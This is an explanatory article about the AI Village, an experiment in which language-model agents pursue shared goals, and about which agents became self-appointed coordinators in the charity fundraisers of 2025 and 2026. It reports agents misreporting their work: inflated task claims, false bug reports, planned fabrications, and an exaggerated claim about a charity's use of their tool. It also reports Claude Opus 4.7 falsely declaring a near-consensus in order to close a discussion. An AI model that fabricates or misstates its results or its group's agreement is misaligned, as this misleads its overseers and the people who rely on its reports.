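# Self-appointed coordinators among the AI agents of the AI Village

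## How the AI Village works

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI models from competing developers spend weeks at a time working alongside one another on open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. The nonprofit Sage runs it through AI Digest, its project for tracking and explaining what current AI can do. The Village has operated on weekdays since April 2025, and anyone can watch it live or replay past days on its website. Sage's staff set the goals and mostly leave the models to work out who does what, and some models have responded by organising the others.

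Each participant is an *agent*, a language model that runs in a loop with tools, a computer and a file of its own notes, so it can act as well as answer questions. Standard tests give a model a narrow task under controlled conditions. According to *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review by staff member Tekofsky, Sage built the Village to see what such tests miss, such as how agents handle ambiguity and what they do when they get stuck.

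Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, pitched his idea for the AI Village to Sage in August 2024. He originally proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, according to the staff's *Season recap of the village*, but Sage started with four agents.

### What an agent has

Visitors to the website see one chat, but each agent has its own Linux computer with full internet access. Until Day 35, in early May 2025, the agents mistakenly believed that they all worked on a single computer. When they work together, an agent must upload a file or send a link before the others can open it, because they can't reach files saved on its machine.

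Besides its computer, each agent has a Google Workspace account for email and online documents, and an account on a code-hosting site where it stores its projects. The agents also share a group chat. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, a set of answers that the staff published in June 2026, describes nearly identical software around every model, with a few exceptions. Gemini agents get extra reminders about clicking. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works by typed commands and sometimes asks another agent to do a job that needs a mouse. Agents must ask the staff for approval before contacting strangers. Sage introduced this rule after agents kept overestimating how welcome their messages would be.

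The staff start a goal by posting a message in the chat and adding a reminder to the text that every agent receives. Most goals have lasted one to four weeks. Some call for joint work, others are contests, and occasionally the staff let the agents choose their own. For part of 2026, agents also had long individual goals. AI Digest's page *Claude Fable 5* shows that agent running its own merchandise store from July until early November. On 11 November the agents took up a common goal, a census of the world's AI agents.

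### One turn of the loop

An agent takes one action at a time. Before each action, the Village's server sends the model a prompt. The prompt begins with text from the staff about the agent's situation, its tools and the goal, followed by the agent's memory file. It ends with recent chat messages from other agents and the agent's own recent actions, along with the thoughts that went with them. The model replies by picking a tool from a menu, for example to click at a pair of coordinates, run a command or post in the chat. The server carries out the choice, takes a screenshot and includes it in the next prompt.

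A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a few hours of computer use would exceed that limit. Every 40 actions, the server encourages the agent to *consolidate*, which means writing down whatever it wants to keep. The software adds this note to the end of the agent's memory file, then starts a new session with the file in the prompt but without the old session's contents. When the file gets too long, the agent has to rewrite it. The software rejects extremely short rewrites so that the agent doesn't lose most of its memory. Claude Fable 5 numbers its consolidations and had reached 427 by 5 November 2026. It keeps older notes in an online archive so that its memory file stays short.

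The memory file carries over from one goal to the next, so an agent that took part in a fundraiser in spring still has whatever it chose to write down about the fundraiser in autumn. It can recover more with a search tool, which passes a question about past dates to another AI that has the chat transcript for those dates. But the agent first has to realise that there is something to look for. Binksmith mentions agents that stop noting that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again.

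The obvious drawback of this design is that agents forget things. Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the Village day by day, describes a less visible one in the essay *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Repeated summarising preserves conclusions better than the doubts that came with them. An agent that half-checks something and records the issue as resolved will read in its next session that it was resolved.

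An agent also knows its colleagues only through its prompt, which contains recent chat and whatever the agent has written about them, but not their screens, reasoning or memories. AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* reproduces a November 2026 memory file in which that agent reminds itself that it is not GPT-5.2, and that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol are two different colleagues. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5* reproduces a file from the same month in which that agent tells itself to reread roughly the last ten chat events before claiming a task, because twice in a row a go-ahead had arrived while it was consolidating and had overtaken its plan.

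Both files also record that Claude Fable 5.2 is the sole lead on the census. A plan from last week that nobody wrote down is, for most purposes, lost, so an agent that wants to direct others has to keep posting or be recorded in their notes to stay in view.

### From four agents to dozens

The number of agents in the Village and the hours they run have both grown a great deal, so a pattern observed in spring 2025 comes from a much smaller group than one observed in autumn 2026.

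| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4 to 5 |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 |
| Summer 2026 | 27 | 8 |
| November 2026 | about 38 | about 8 |

Tekofsky gives the figures for 2025, Binksmith those for June 2026 and Kozobarich those for the summer. The increase to eight hours came within weeks of Binksmith's answers. By July, the updated version on the project's blog, AI Village, gave the agents' hours as 9am to 5pm Pacific time. The last row is an estimate based on AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which lists 501 active hours over 64 days for that agent and includes a chart of who directs whom, with 38 agents named. The chart leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, so the true number of agents is probably a little higher.

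The lineup changes mostly through new arrivals, since Sage adds each leading developer's new model as it comes out and agents seldom leave. The staff retired Grok 4, which could not work the tools, and o3, which kept spreading invented information. Other agents left when developers shut down old models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined on 24 April 2025 according to the timeline on AI Digest's site, was still on the chart nineteen months later. By 5 December 2026, AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* listed 64 past and present agents. The newest, near the top of the list, include GLM-5.4, Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2.

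### Two rooms, and who may speak in them

One chat is hard to follow with this many agents, so in 2026 the staff usually split it into two rooms. #best holds the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model. The other agents go into #rest. The staff wanted to watch the newest models without older ones distracting them, and to compare how the older and smaller models manage. In one week of March 2026, for example, #best consisted of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two rooms worked on separate copies of the same computer game. The split is not permanent. During the census, Claude Fable 5.1 was in a room called #general, according to its notes.

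The staff post a kick-off message in the chat and then, by Binksmith's estimate, one to four steering messages a week. They step in when the software breaks or when the agents have a reasonable misunderstanding about their environment. They sometimes also step in when the group has wandered far from the goal, but often they let it wander to see what happens.

Idle agents also receive automatic nudges. Kozobarich connects these with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repeatedly promised that this time it would make progress, then quit 80 minutes early and needed several nudges to start working again. Claude Fable 5.1 studied the Village's logs in September 2026 and found that 1,574 automated nudges had produced no lasting change, while one edit to the standing prompt raised a small habit in how agents write commands from 0% to 78% in three days. This comes from an AI-written summary of the agent's own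 research, so the evidence is limited. It does fit how the loop works, because a chat message eventually drops out of the prompt, while a standing instruction appears at every turn.

In the first months, viewers could post too. They helped agents that were stuck, sent them on side quests and occasionally trolled them, so some of what looks like an agent's initiative in that period began as a human's suggestion. Tekofsky says this ended midway through the merchandise contest, in which each agent ran its own online store. According to the timeline, the contest ran from 26 June to mid-July 2025. Binksmith says viewers could post from April to August. Tekofsky's date is more specific, but any claim that an agent acted alone in July or August 2025 still needs to be checked against the log.

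The agents still get outside input through the web and email. One viewer who can read the chat but not write in it has had Claude Fable 5 relay her questions and suggestions to dozens of other agents.

### What the records are worth

Sage publishes nearly everything the agents produce. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, contains about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million turns of computer use, with screenshots. Researchers have to apply for access. The dataset leaves out the exact prompts, and the staff have redacted passwords and some personal information. It includes a dated log of changes to the software. Anyone comparing agents' behavior over time needs this log, because an agent may behave differently from one month to another simply because the staff changed its instructions.

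The chat log is very strong evidence of who posted what and when. It is much weaker evidence of what happened, because agents misread their screens and misreport their work. AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's account as a claim and to check it against the screenshots. By October 2025 the agents had filed so many reports of software bugs that the staff told them, in a message on AI Digest's timeline, that the bugs were not real. The agents had made mistakes with the mouse and keyboard. An agent's announcement that a task is finished, or that a colleague has agreed to something elsewhere, deserves the same caution.

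The website also shows summaries of the agents' reasoning. Staff reviewed 109,000 of these summaries and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. The summaries can therefore reveal a stated plan to fabricate, but the absence of one does not show that an agent was honest, because Tekofsky also reports self-serving falsehoods with no sign of intent in the reasoning beforehand.

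Memory files are the best evidence of what an agent carried into its next session, including whom it regarded as being in charge. Binksmith, in Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, says they offer a peek into the agents' "personalities", because each agent tracks different things. But the files can be very unreliable about the outside world. Kozobarich reports that the charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automatic rejection of the agents' tool for checking eligibility for benefits. The agents recorded this as proof of the tool's value. By the end of the campaign, they were writing to prospects that Heifer's teams used it to check more than 100 million people.

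The website's summaries of each goal and each agent are the most convenient records, but they need the most care. A Claude model writes them from the chat without seeing inside the computer sessions, so they repeat errors made in the chat. The site labels each one as possibly inaccurate. According to the summary for the summer 2025 benchmark goal, Claude Opus 4 raced through more than 50 tests. Tekofsky, who works for the summary's publisher, reports that Opus 4 claimed more than 50 but had done only a fraction of them.

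Posts by the staff are the better secondary source. The staff know the software, can open every log and are frank about failures. Tekofsky and Binksmith wrote nearly all the posts on the project's blog, AI Village (2026), which also has one guest post by Kozobarich. The posts are selective, and Binksmith concedes that the staff report only a fraction of what the agents do and miss much of the rest. The posts also describe a single run, usually with one copy of each model.

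The newer agent pages show how often each agent directs others, how often the others agree, and how often they follow through. These counts are the most direct evidence of leadership in the records, but they vary with the period and the set of agents in the chart. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 is listed at +0.5 delegations an hour on Claude Fable 5's page, which charts six agents, and at +0.3 on Claude Fable 5.1's page, which charts 38.

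## What counts as a self-appointed coordinator

Some agents in the Village gave many directions because the group had elected them, and others issued rules and reports that nobody acted on. Neither kind of agent is a self-appointed coordinator in the sense used here, which has three conditions:

1. The agent performs *organising acts*. It proposes the plan, assigns tasks, sets deadlines, keeps the common record or declares what the group has decided.
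2. Nobody gave it the role. The staff didn't appoint it, the agents didn't vote for it, and no human in the chat told it to take charge.
3. There is *uptake*, meaning that at least some other agents act on its directions. Thanks and praise don't count.

This is a working definition. The nearest established term is *emergent leader*, used in research on human groups for a member who comes to lead without formal authority. Psychologists often identify emergent leaders by asking group members which of them led. *Testing the babble hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) found that people who spoke more in a small group were more likely to be seen as its leader, even after allowing for intelligence and personality. Asking the agents would work less well, because they praise each other freely. Uptake is a better guide, since the logs record what each agent did next.

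The definition applies to a stretch of work, so an agent that coordinates in the morning can still follow another agent's directions that afternoon. An agent can meet the definition even if its directions are bad or it didn't want to lead.

### Agreement and follow-through

Agents in the Village nearly always agree to each other's requests but carry them out less often. AI Digest's *o3* lists 192 requests from OpenAI's o3, which gave directions for much of 2025. The other agents agreed to 96% of these requests and carried out 71%, so they failed to do about a quarter of what they had agreed to. According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, that agent received 116 requests, agreed to 99% of them and carried out 81%.

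A researcher can check whether an agent took up a particular instruction by comparing the chat with AI Digest's records, which include a stated purpose for each of about 37,000 computer sessions. For example, if one agent tells another to build a spreadsheet, the researcher can see whether the second agent opened a session to build one.

Even then, the timing can mislead. The staff usually give all the agents in a room the same goal, so an agent that starts researching charities after a colleague asks it to may have been about to do so anyway. The evidence that an agent followed a direction is stronger when it drops what it was doing, or does something so specific that only the direction explains it.

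### Achieving, writing, specialising and holding office

An agent can get the most done without directing anyone. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet "unambiguously our top performer" in the first fundraiser, but the agent made only 24 requests over its whole stay, about a fifth as many as it received.

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of an agent that wrote a lot but directed very little. It joined in mid-April 2025, during the fundraiser, and posted 46 chat messages an hour, more than any other agent of its time. Many of these messages look like organising, since GPT-4.1 logged what its colleagues were doing, restated the rules and announced that its protocols "remain current and peer-acknowledged". AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* reproduces the agent's memory file, which describes its role as auditing, logging everyone's actions and enforcing protocol. The page's summary calls it the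 Village's "self-appointed Chief Compliance Officer".

But no other agents complied with GPT-4.1, the compliance officer. Tekofsky reports that it wrote many Google Docs that nobody used, filed incorrect reports on other agents' activity, and abandoned tasks it had taken on. On Day 34, it wrote as if it were in charge while it was waiting for another agent, posting more than 40 nearly identical messages in half an hour to say that it was pausing its review because o3 had locked the email drafts.

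AI Digest also lists six occasions on which GPT-4.1 asked a colleague to do something, and the colleague did it every time. So the others weren't defying GPT-4.1. It seldom gave them anything they could act on, and made only six requests in 64 hours, compared with the 24 it received. Those six requests could be called coordination, but GPT-4.1 did not coordinate the fundraiser, because the protocols and audits that took up most of its messages had no visible effect on anyone else's work.

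This differs from what research on talkative humans would suggest, and the pattern recurs a year later. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports 3.8 messages an hour for that agent and 15.6 for GPT-5.4, yet Opus 4.7 directs others more. Perhaps talk matters less in a chat room because nobody has to wait for a speaker to finish, as people do in a meeting. An agent can read forty messages about a locked draft and carry on with its own work.

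A specialist can own an important task without directing anyone. During the fundraiser the agents divided up the social media platforms, and OpenAI's o1 became their Reddit ambassador. It tried to collect karma, the points that Reddit users give each other's comments, so that it could later post in the relevant forums, but Reddit suspended it as a bot first. The job was part of a joint plan, but it consisted entirely of o1's own commenting, and AI Digest's *o1* lists one request made and one received. o1 once announced that it was waiting for two Claude agents to finish some research, after which it would "coordinate next steps and wrap this all up", but it never did. A stated intention to coordinate counts as an organising act only if the agent then gives someone a direction.

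The distinction is harder to draw when the specialist's task is keeping the group's shared record. An agent that owns the donation tracker may only be entering numbers, or it may be telling the other agents what to report and when. The tracker looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the messages around it.

GPT-4o, one of the original four agents, was eager but mostly followed. According to AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, it accepted supporting jobs such as checking donation totals, and when a human told it on the first day to stop using its computer, it stopped at once. It also drafted rewards for reaching fundraising milestones, from social media shout-outs at $500 to virtual meetings at $2,500, and its memory file suggests that the team adopted them. But this proposal only covered what to offer donors and didn't assign work to anyone. The evidence on GPT-4o is thin,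 because AI Digest counts no requests to or from it. Its reputation as a follower rests on a model-written summary, which also wrongly says that it served until Day 190, although it left after 12 days.

A self-appointed coordinator does the same work as an official leader, but nobody else gave it the role. DeepSeek-V3.2 became an official leader by winning a runoff vote among the agents in January 2026, according to AI Digest. In June, the staff told the agents in #best to follow a leader that the staff had trained. AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* lists 111 requests from this leader in 27 hours, and the other agents carried out 99% of them. o3's colleagues carried out a much smaller share of its requests, but they were free to ignore it, whereas the staff had made following the trained leader the agents' only goal.

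AI Digest's counts for these agents, over the periods its charts cover, are as follows:

| Agent | Chat messages per hour | Requests made | Share carried out | Requests received | Net directing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.0 |
| o1 | 11.3 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.1 | 6 | 100% | 24 | −0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.5 | 24 | 79% | 116 | −0.1 |
| o3 | 13.9 | 192 | 71% | 51 | +0.3 |
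| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.8 | 95 | 88% | 74 | +0.4 |
| Fine-Tuned Leader | 3.6 | 111 | 99% | 12 | +3.7 |

The last column appears to be requests made minus requests received, divided by hours in the Village. For GPT-4.1, this gives (6 − 24) / 64, which rounds to −0.3. An agent can therefore score near zero if it exchanges almost no requests, like GPT-4o, or if it makes and receives many in similar numbers. The formula doesn't match the published rate for Opus 4.7. It gives about 0.02 over all 1,089 of that agent's hours, so the published rate probably covers a much shorter period.

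### The opening of Day 420

On 26 May 2026, the 420th day of the Village, the staff asked the four agents then in #best to fine-tune their own leader, which meant training an existing model further on a small set of examples of how a leader should respond. The agents were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The staff named no organiser, and viewers could no longer post in the chat, so any agent that organised the work would be doing it without being asked.

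Opus 4.7 read the documentation for Tinker, the training service they were to use. According to AI Digest's summary, it then asked the group what the leader should be good at, what personality it should have, and what data they should train it on. This was organising because it set the agenda, though nobody had acted on that agenda yet.

GPT-5.5 wrote a message describing the leader's personality. It wanted a manager who would hand out tasks and have no particular vision of its own. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, the staff's account, opens with this message, whereas the summary opens with Opus 4.7's questions. The order matters a little because if GPT-5.5 was answering those questions, Opus 4.7 already had a colleague working through its agenda. GPT-5.5 shaped the product on its own initiative if it wrote first. In either case, GPT-5.5 influenced the result without assigning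 anyone a task.

Opus 4.7 then suggested starting from a very small model, Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. Small models are quick and cheap to train, which is useful for early trials. But Tinker didn't offer the Llama model, and AI Village points out that a model this small could barely navigate the Village's software. While the others were still getting oriented, Opus 4.7 also drafted ten scenarios with the responses it wanted from the leader. In one, the leader is very kind about an agent that hasn't replied for four hours, and another covers how to avoid forced consensus.

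Drafting examples is ordinary work on the task, and any of the four could have done it. But in a group without a chair, whoever drafts first gets some control over the plan, because accepting a draft takes the others less effort than arguing with it.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did argue for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because it expected 35 billion parameters to perform better than 8 billion. Opus 4.7 did not take up the suggestion. GPT-5.5 had gone quiet, and Opus 4.7 assumed that it agreed. Opus 4.7 told Kimi K2.6 that the group had nearly reached a consensus and only needed Kimi's agreement, which Kimi gave.

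Up to this point, Opus 4.7 had one colleague's agreement and little uptake. Kimi then chose Days 405 to 409 of the Village's history as a source of examples of good leadership, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 searched those days. The 25 examples they collected and Opus 4.7's ten scenarios made up the first training set. By the end of the day, the agents had trained a leader, and the staff had deployed it and then withdrawn it after eight minutes of silence, as AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader* describes.

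Opus 4.7 began to organise with its three questions, and became the coordinator when Kimi and GPT-5.5 started producing material for its plan. It ran the most successful training runs, and much of what followed was Opus 4.7 carrying out its own proposal, so it could be seen as simply the hardest worker. But two other agents also supplied or looked for data to go with its scenarios, and hard work alone wouldn't explain why the group went ahead with a small model after Gemini had asked for a bigger one.

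The role lasted until the third day, when the staff told the agents to give up on tiny models and train a copy of Kimi K2.6 instead. According to AI Village, Kimi then "went from cheerleader to true leader".

### Declaring a consensus

When Opus 4.7 told Kimi that agreement was near, it was the only one of the four agents clearly in favour of a small model. Gemini had proposed a larger one, GPT-5.5 had been silent and Kimi had yet to answer. The statement was false as a report on the state of the group, though Opus 4.7 may have made it as a way of leading.

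In its defence, people who chair meetings often say "I think we're agreed" before it is quite true. They are proposing to end the discussion, and anyone who disagrees can speak up. Gemini had made its proposal to the group, so Opus 4.7 wasn't hiding it from Kimi. The choice of a first model was also easy to reverse, and waiting for every agent to respond takes time from a working day of only four hours.

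The defence works less well in the Village than in a meeting, where someone who stays silent has at least heard the discussion. A silent agent may be in the middle of a computer session or rewriting its memory, so its silence is weak evidence of anything. Kimi was also not a very independent check. AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* ranks it as the most directed of the 12 agents in its chart, at −0.5 an hour, although it agreed to 89% of requests, a lower share than Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4.1.

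Opus 4.7 may have known that what it wrote was untrue, as AI Village's word "pretends" implies. But an agent that had counted silence as a yes and lost track of Gemini's message would have written much the same thing, so the wording alone doesn't show that Opus 4.7 meant to deceive.

Opus 4.7 was probably doing both. Its statement closed the discussion and got work started, which makes it an organising act whether or not it was true. Opus 4.7 could also have led without saying anything false. It could have told Kimi that it preferred the small model, that Gemini wanted a larger one and that GPT-5.5 hadn't answered, and then asked for Kimi's view. Kimi would then have known that it had a deciding vote.

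Kimi agreed to what it had been falsely told was nearly the group's decision, so its cooperation doesn't show that it accepted Opus 4.7 as the one who decides. An agent can direct a group this way even if none of its colleagues think of it as their leader.

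## Doing the work and directing it: the fundraisers of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 and again in April 2026, the staff told the agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could for it. The agents had no official leader in either year. The models and much of their situation had changed by 2026, but the repeated goal allows a rough comparison of which agents did the work and which directed it.

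### Choosing a charity in 2025

Four agents started the first fundraiser: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to organise the research. According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, it announced within minutes that it would create a document to compile information about possible charities. A shared document would have given Claude 3.5 Sonnet some control over the choice of charity, since it would have decided what went in. But the others also made files. o1 built a comparison spreadsheet, as Binksmith reports in *Introducing the AI Village*, and GPT-4o spent hours of the first day trying to share a Google Doc, entering the other agents' email addresses one at a time.

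After much deliberation, the agents chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements. Binksmith doesn't say who proposed the charity. GPT-4o had said it liked the World Wildlife Fund. o1 may have had the most influence, because, according to AI Digest, it studied the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and reported that Helen Keller International could save a life for about $3,500. The agents' fundraising target was also $3,500.

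Some European supporters then found they couldn't donate because of restrictions on cross-border giving. As Claude Sonnet explained in *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, the agents opened a second page for these supporters, with the same target, to raise money for the Malaria Consortium.

### What Claude 3.7 Sonnet did

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced most of what the public saw. According to Tekofsky, it set up the first page on the donation site JustGiving while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trying and failing to do the same. It created a Twitter account and kept it active, hosted a question-and-answer session, sent out a press release, and posted about the campaign on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism.

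The other agents finished much less. o1 spent six days trying to email the press release with a PDF attached. Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced for days that it had just finished drafting a press release, and continued to do so even after noticing that it was repeating itself.

The agents divided the social media platforms loosely, and nobody seems to have enforced the division. GPT-4o spent several days trying to get onto Reddit, which was o1's platform, and o1 tried to log in to Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was posting. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a working campaign going on any platform. Its Twitter account had 177 followers by 23 April, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory file.

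AI Digest's model-written summary describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as often the team's "methodical planner", but the request counts don't suggest that it ran the fundraiser. AI Digest's chart of the seven models that took part puts it at a net −0.1 requests an hour, the same as over its whole stay. If that rate held for the fundraiser's 66 hours, the agent received only three to ten more requests than it made.

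It may still have influenced what the others did without asking them for anything. On 14 April, GPT-4o spent five computer sessions in a row on the Twitter question session, preparing for it, watching for questions and working on replies. Yet AI Digest counts no requests to GPT-4o from any agent. A viewer may have suggested it, or GPT-4o may have joined in because the session was already happening and there was something to do. An agent that gets an account or an event working influences its colleagues by giving them something to work on, but it isn't coordinating them.

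o3 is a better candidate for coordinator. It replaced o1 on 16 April, and it has the only rate clearly above zero on the seven-model chart, at +0.4 an hour. This is a little surprising, since Tekofsky describes o3 in this period as a specialist that made images for the campaign in Canva and ChatGPT. The explanation may lie in the dates. The chart leaves out the agents that joined on 22 and 23 May, so it probably stops before then, but it may include the first days of the next goal, an event in San Francisco. Some of o3's directing may belong to the event.

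### Trackers and documents

An agent can also gain influence by keeping the record that the others rely on. If only one agent can open a spreadsheet, the rest have to send it their updates, and it decides what to enter. According to AI Digest, o3 set up a donation tracker, which put it in a good position to gain influence this way.

But the tracker held little worth controlling, because JustGiving showed the totals publicly. Any agent could look them up, and several did so repeatedly. Tekofsky lists duplicated tracking among the team's stumbles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had a donor tracking system, and on 23 April, just before it left the Village, it opened four sessions in 15 minutes to verify donations. The checking did not produce a reliable record. The memory file it left behind gives a combined total of $1,678, although the two amounts listed beneath add up to $1,704, and it lists three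 supporters for the Malaria Consortium in one place and four in another.

Access mattered more when a file had no public equivalent. Agents could not share the images they made until Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined late in April, thought of sending a banner through the file-sharing service LimeWire. In August 2025, during a later project, only o3 could open the link to a Google Form until a human found the right address two days later, according to AI Digest. Sole control of the form made o3 necessary, but it was useless because o3 became a bottleneck and nobody else could contribute.

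The staff were more worried about the number of documents. The agents spent so much time on Google Docs, progress trackers and "insight reports" that the staff had to urge them to do something else. By Day 8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written a strategic action plan, a social media schedule and an analysis re-evaluating the goal, among other things. But its net rate of directing was zero, and there is little sign that anyone worked from its plans, so they were closer to GPT-4.1's audits than to coordination.

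Donations do not seem to have risen with the paperwork either. o1's memory file put the total at $400 when o1 left in mid-April, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's put it at about $1,700 on 23 April. Most of the money therefore arrived in roughly a week, soon after the Twitter question session, and the last two weeks added only about $300. On 9 May, the final day, the agents' forum post *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* reported $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine supporters for the Malaria Consortium, together 28% of the combined target. Tekofsky gives the same two sums as the final result.

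### A campaign without a lead agent

A year later, the agents chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF), which provides emergency medical care. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the participants, called the choice unanimous and named no proposer in *We are 5 AI Agents who built a 29-page Charity Website*, posted on DEV, a site for programmers. Its account needs some caution because it was also asking readers for donations. For example, it wrote that the agents had worked entirely on their own, although a human supporter known as Minuteandone suggested projects and reported faults throughout much of the campaign.

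Claude Opus 4.6 created the donation page, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in 2025. In *AI Village Turns 1*, it asked for $5,000 under the username claude.opus.46.model. Gemini doesn't say who started the campaign website, which grew to 29 pages. Opus 4.6 is the most likely founder, since AI Digest lists the campaign's code among that agent's projects and Gemini credits it with much of the site's design. Opus 4.7 also worked on the design, but it didn't join the Village until 17 April, two weeks into the campaign.

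The other agents had fairly distinct jobs. GPT-5.4 designed the data files and ran the Twitter account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote comments on outside forums and more than 34 articles for ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro posted updates through a web browser because its screen still worked and its teammates' displays had frozen, so no agent needed authority over it to give it that job.

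They divided the commenting much less evenly. Tekofsky, in *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), counts 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a platform with 37 writers. Claude Opus had written 187,270 of them, and everyone else had written the other 190.

Gemini says that the team had no central lead agent and coordinated through the chat and changes to the shared code. The counts of requests on AI Digest's chart for Opus 4.7 fit this description, with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each at +0.1 an hour and Gemini 3.1 Pro at −0.1. This support is weak because the chart includes agents that joined well after the fundraiser, so it must cover other goals.

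Shared code probably made directions less necessary. In 2025, an agent that wanted to work on a colleague's document first had to get the colleague to share it, which could take days. In 2026, every agent could edit the website. When a faulty editing command turned "$360 raised" into "$60 raised", Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 corrected all 29 pages. According to Gemini, they could act quickly because everyone was watching the live site.

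Having no leader also meant that nobody was responsible for checking the plan. The 2025 fundraiser had raised $1,984, but the agents believed the total was $232, a figure they had found on one agent's page, and they organised the first part of the campaign around beating it. On 10 April they had $235 from six donors. gemini-3-1-pro celebrated in *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, and AI Village's *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (2026) set a new goal of $250 for the last hour and a half before the deadline. The staff had published a recap with "$2,000" in its title, and the agents could search the Village's history, but they kept using the wrong number until Binksmith corrected them on 14 April, after the campaign had continued past its first deadline.

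One agent, presumably Gemini since the message was addressed to the other three, then announced in the chat that the agents needed more than $2,000 to beat the record. Although setting a target is an organising act, the agent was passing on a correction from the staff, and the new target followed directly from it.

### Proving that the campaign was genuine

The agents thought that trust was their biggest problem. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, gemini-3-1-pro writes that they addressed it by publishing the donation total in a file that other programs could read, keeping public logs of their checks and opening discussions where anyone could ask questions. GPT-5.4 wrote a schema for the file, a formal description of what it may contain. In AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, they listed $205 from the donation site Every.org and $0 from MSF's own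 fundraising platform, with links so readers could check both. They called this approach the "triangulation effect", meaning that people will trust a figure more if they find it in several places.

Strangers have good reason to be suspicious when an AI asks them for money, so the agents were right to think about this. But Every.org passed the donations to MSF, and the agents never handled the money. Every.org also displayed the total, and copying it to more places added little credibility because every copy came from the same source.

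The elaborate checks also failed to catch the error in the campaign's boldest claim. The agents could prove to the dollar how much they had raised, but they announced a record when they were about $1,750 short of it. In the post that included the triangulation, they also called the fundraiser their "first major project", although the Village had been running for a year.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini posted several comments about the campaign on the EA Forum, including updates when the total reached $65 and $115. A reader replied by pointing the two agents to the forum's spam rules and said they hadn't made clear what MSF had to do with effective altruism. Minuteandone objected to an automatic thank-you letter generator because the letters weren't personal and didn't come from the agents. A machine-readable total doesn't resolve either complaint. A leader might have noticed this and moved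 the effort elsewhere, but one with the same ideas about trust as the agents could also have ordered more verification.

### Promoting the campaign to other AIs

In 2026 the Village's agents promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI agents, according to Tekofsky. Tekofsky traces this to the previous week, when they had been contacting agents outside the Village. AI agents seldom have money, but many have human users who do. Minuteandone suggested the message "Tell your human to donate to MSF", and the Village's agents adopted it.

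The staff's rules made this habit easy to keep. Binksmith notes that the approval requirement applies to humans but not to AIs outside the Village. The rules can't fully explain the habit, however, because the agents were already active on platforms for AIs before 14 April, when AI Digest describes the approval tool as new. The tool malfunctioned on its first day and lost all their requests. The next day, staff fixed it and told the agents to be more creative than just posting links. The agents responded with games, videos and a poem that would unlock when donations reached $500.

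Writing to other AIs brought in two donors. One donation came from a Claude Opus 4.6 outside the Village and its human user, Evan, who mentioned their earlier exchange with the agents. The other donor was the person who had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Two donors is few for 187,270 comments, but GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers on Twitter, so the agents didn't already have a large human audience to write to instead.

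Opus 4.7 recognised the problem soon after it joined. It published six essays on ClawPrint, then another admitting that donations hadn't moved for seven hours. Its diagnosis was right, but it kept writing, and the series eventually reached 33 posts, several of them retractions. In the fundraiser it joined a campaign with an established routine and mostly added to the output, whereas a month later it took charge of training the leader.

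Kimi K2.6 also arrived in the last days. According to AI Digest's model-written summary, both newcomers brought fresh approaches to the writing, but its only examples are from Opus 4.7. Tekofsky says Kimi achieved nothing notable and picked up the group's bad habits by spamming message boards for agents and then waiting.

### Comparing the totals

The second fundraiser ended with $510, about a quarter of the first year's total.

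| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Viewers could post in the chat | Yes | No |
| Approval tool for contacting strangers | No | From 14 April |

The donor count for 2025 adds up the supporters of both pages, so it may count some people twice.

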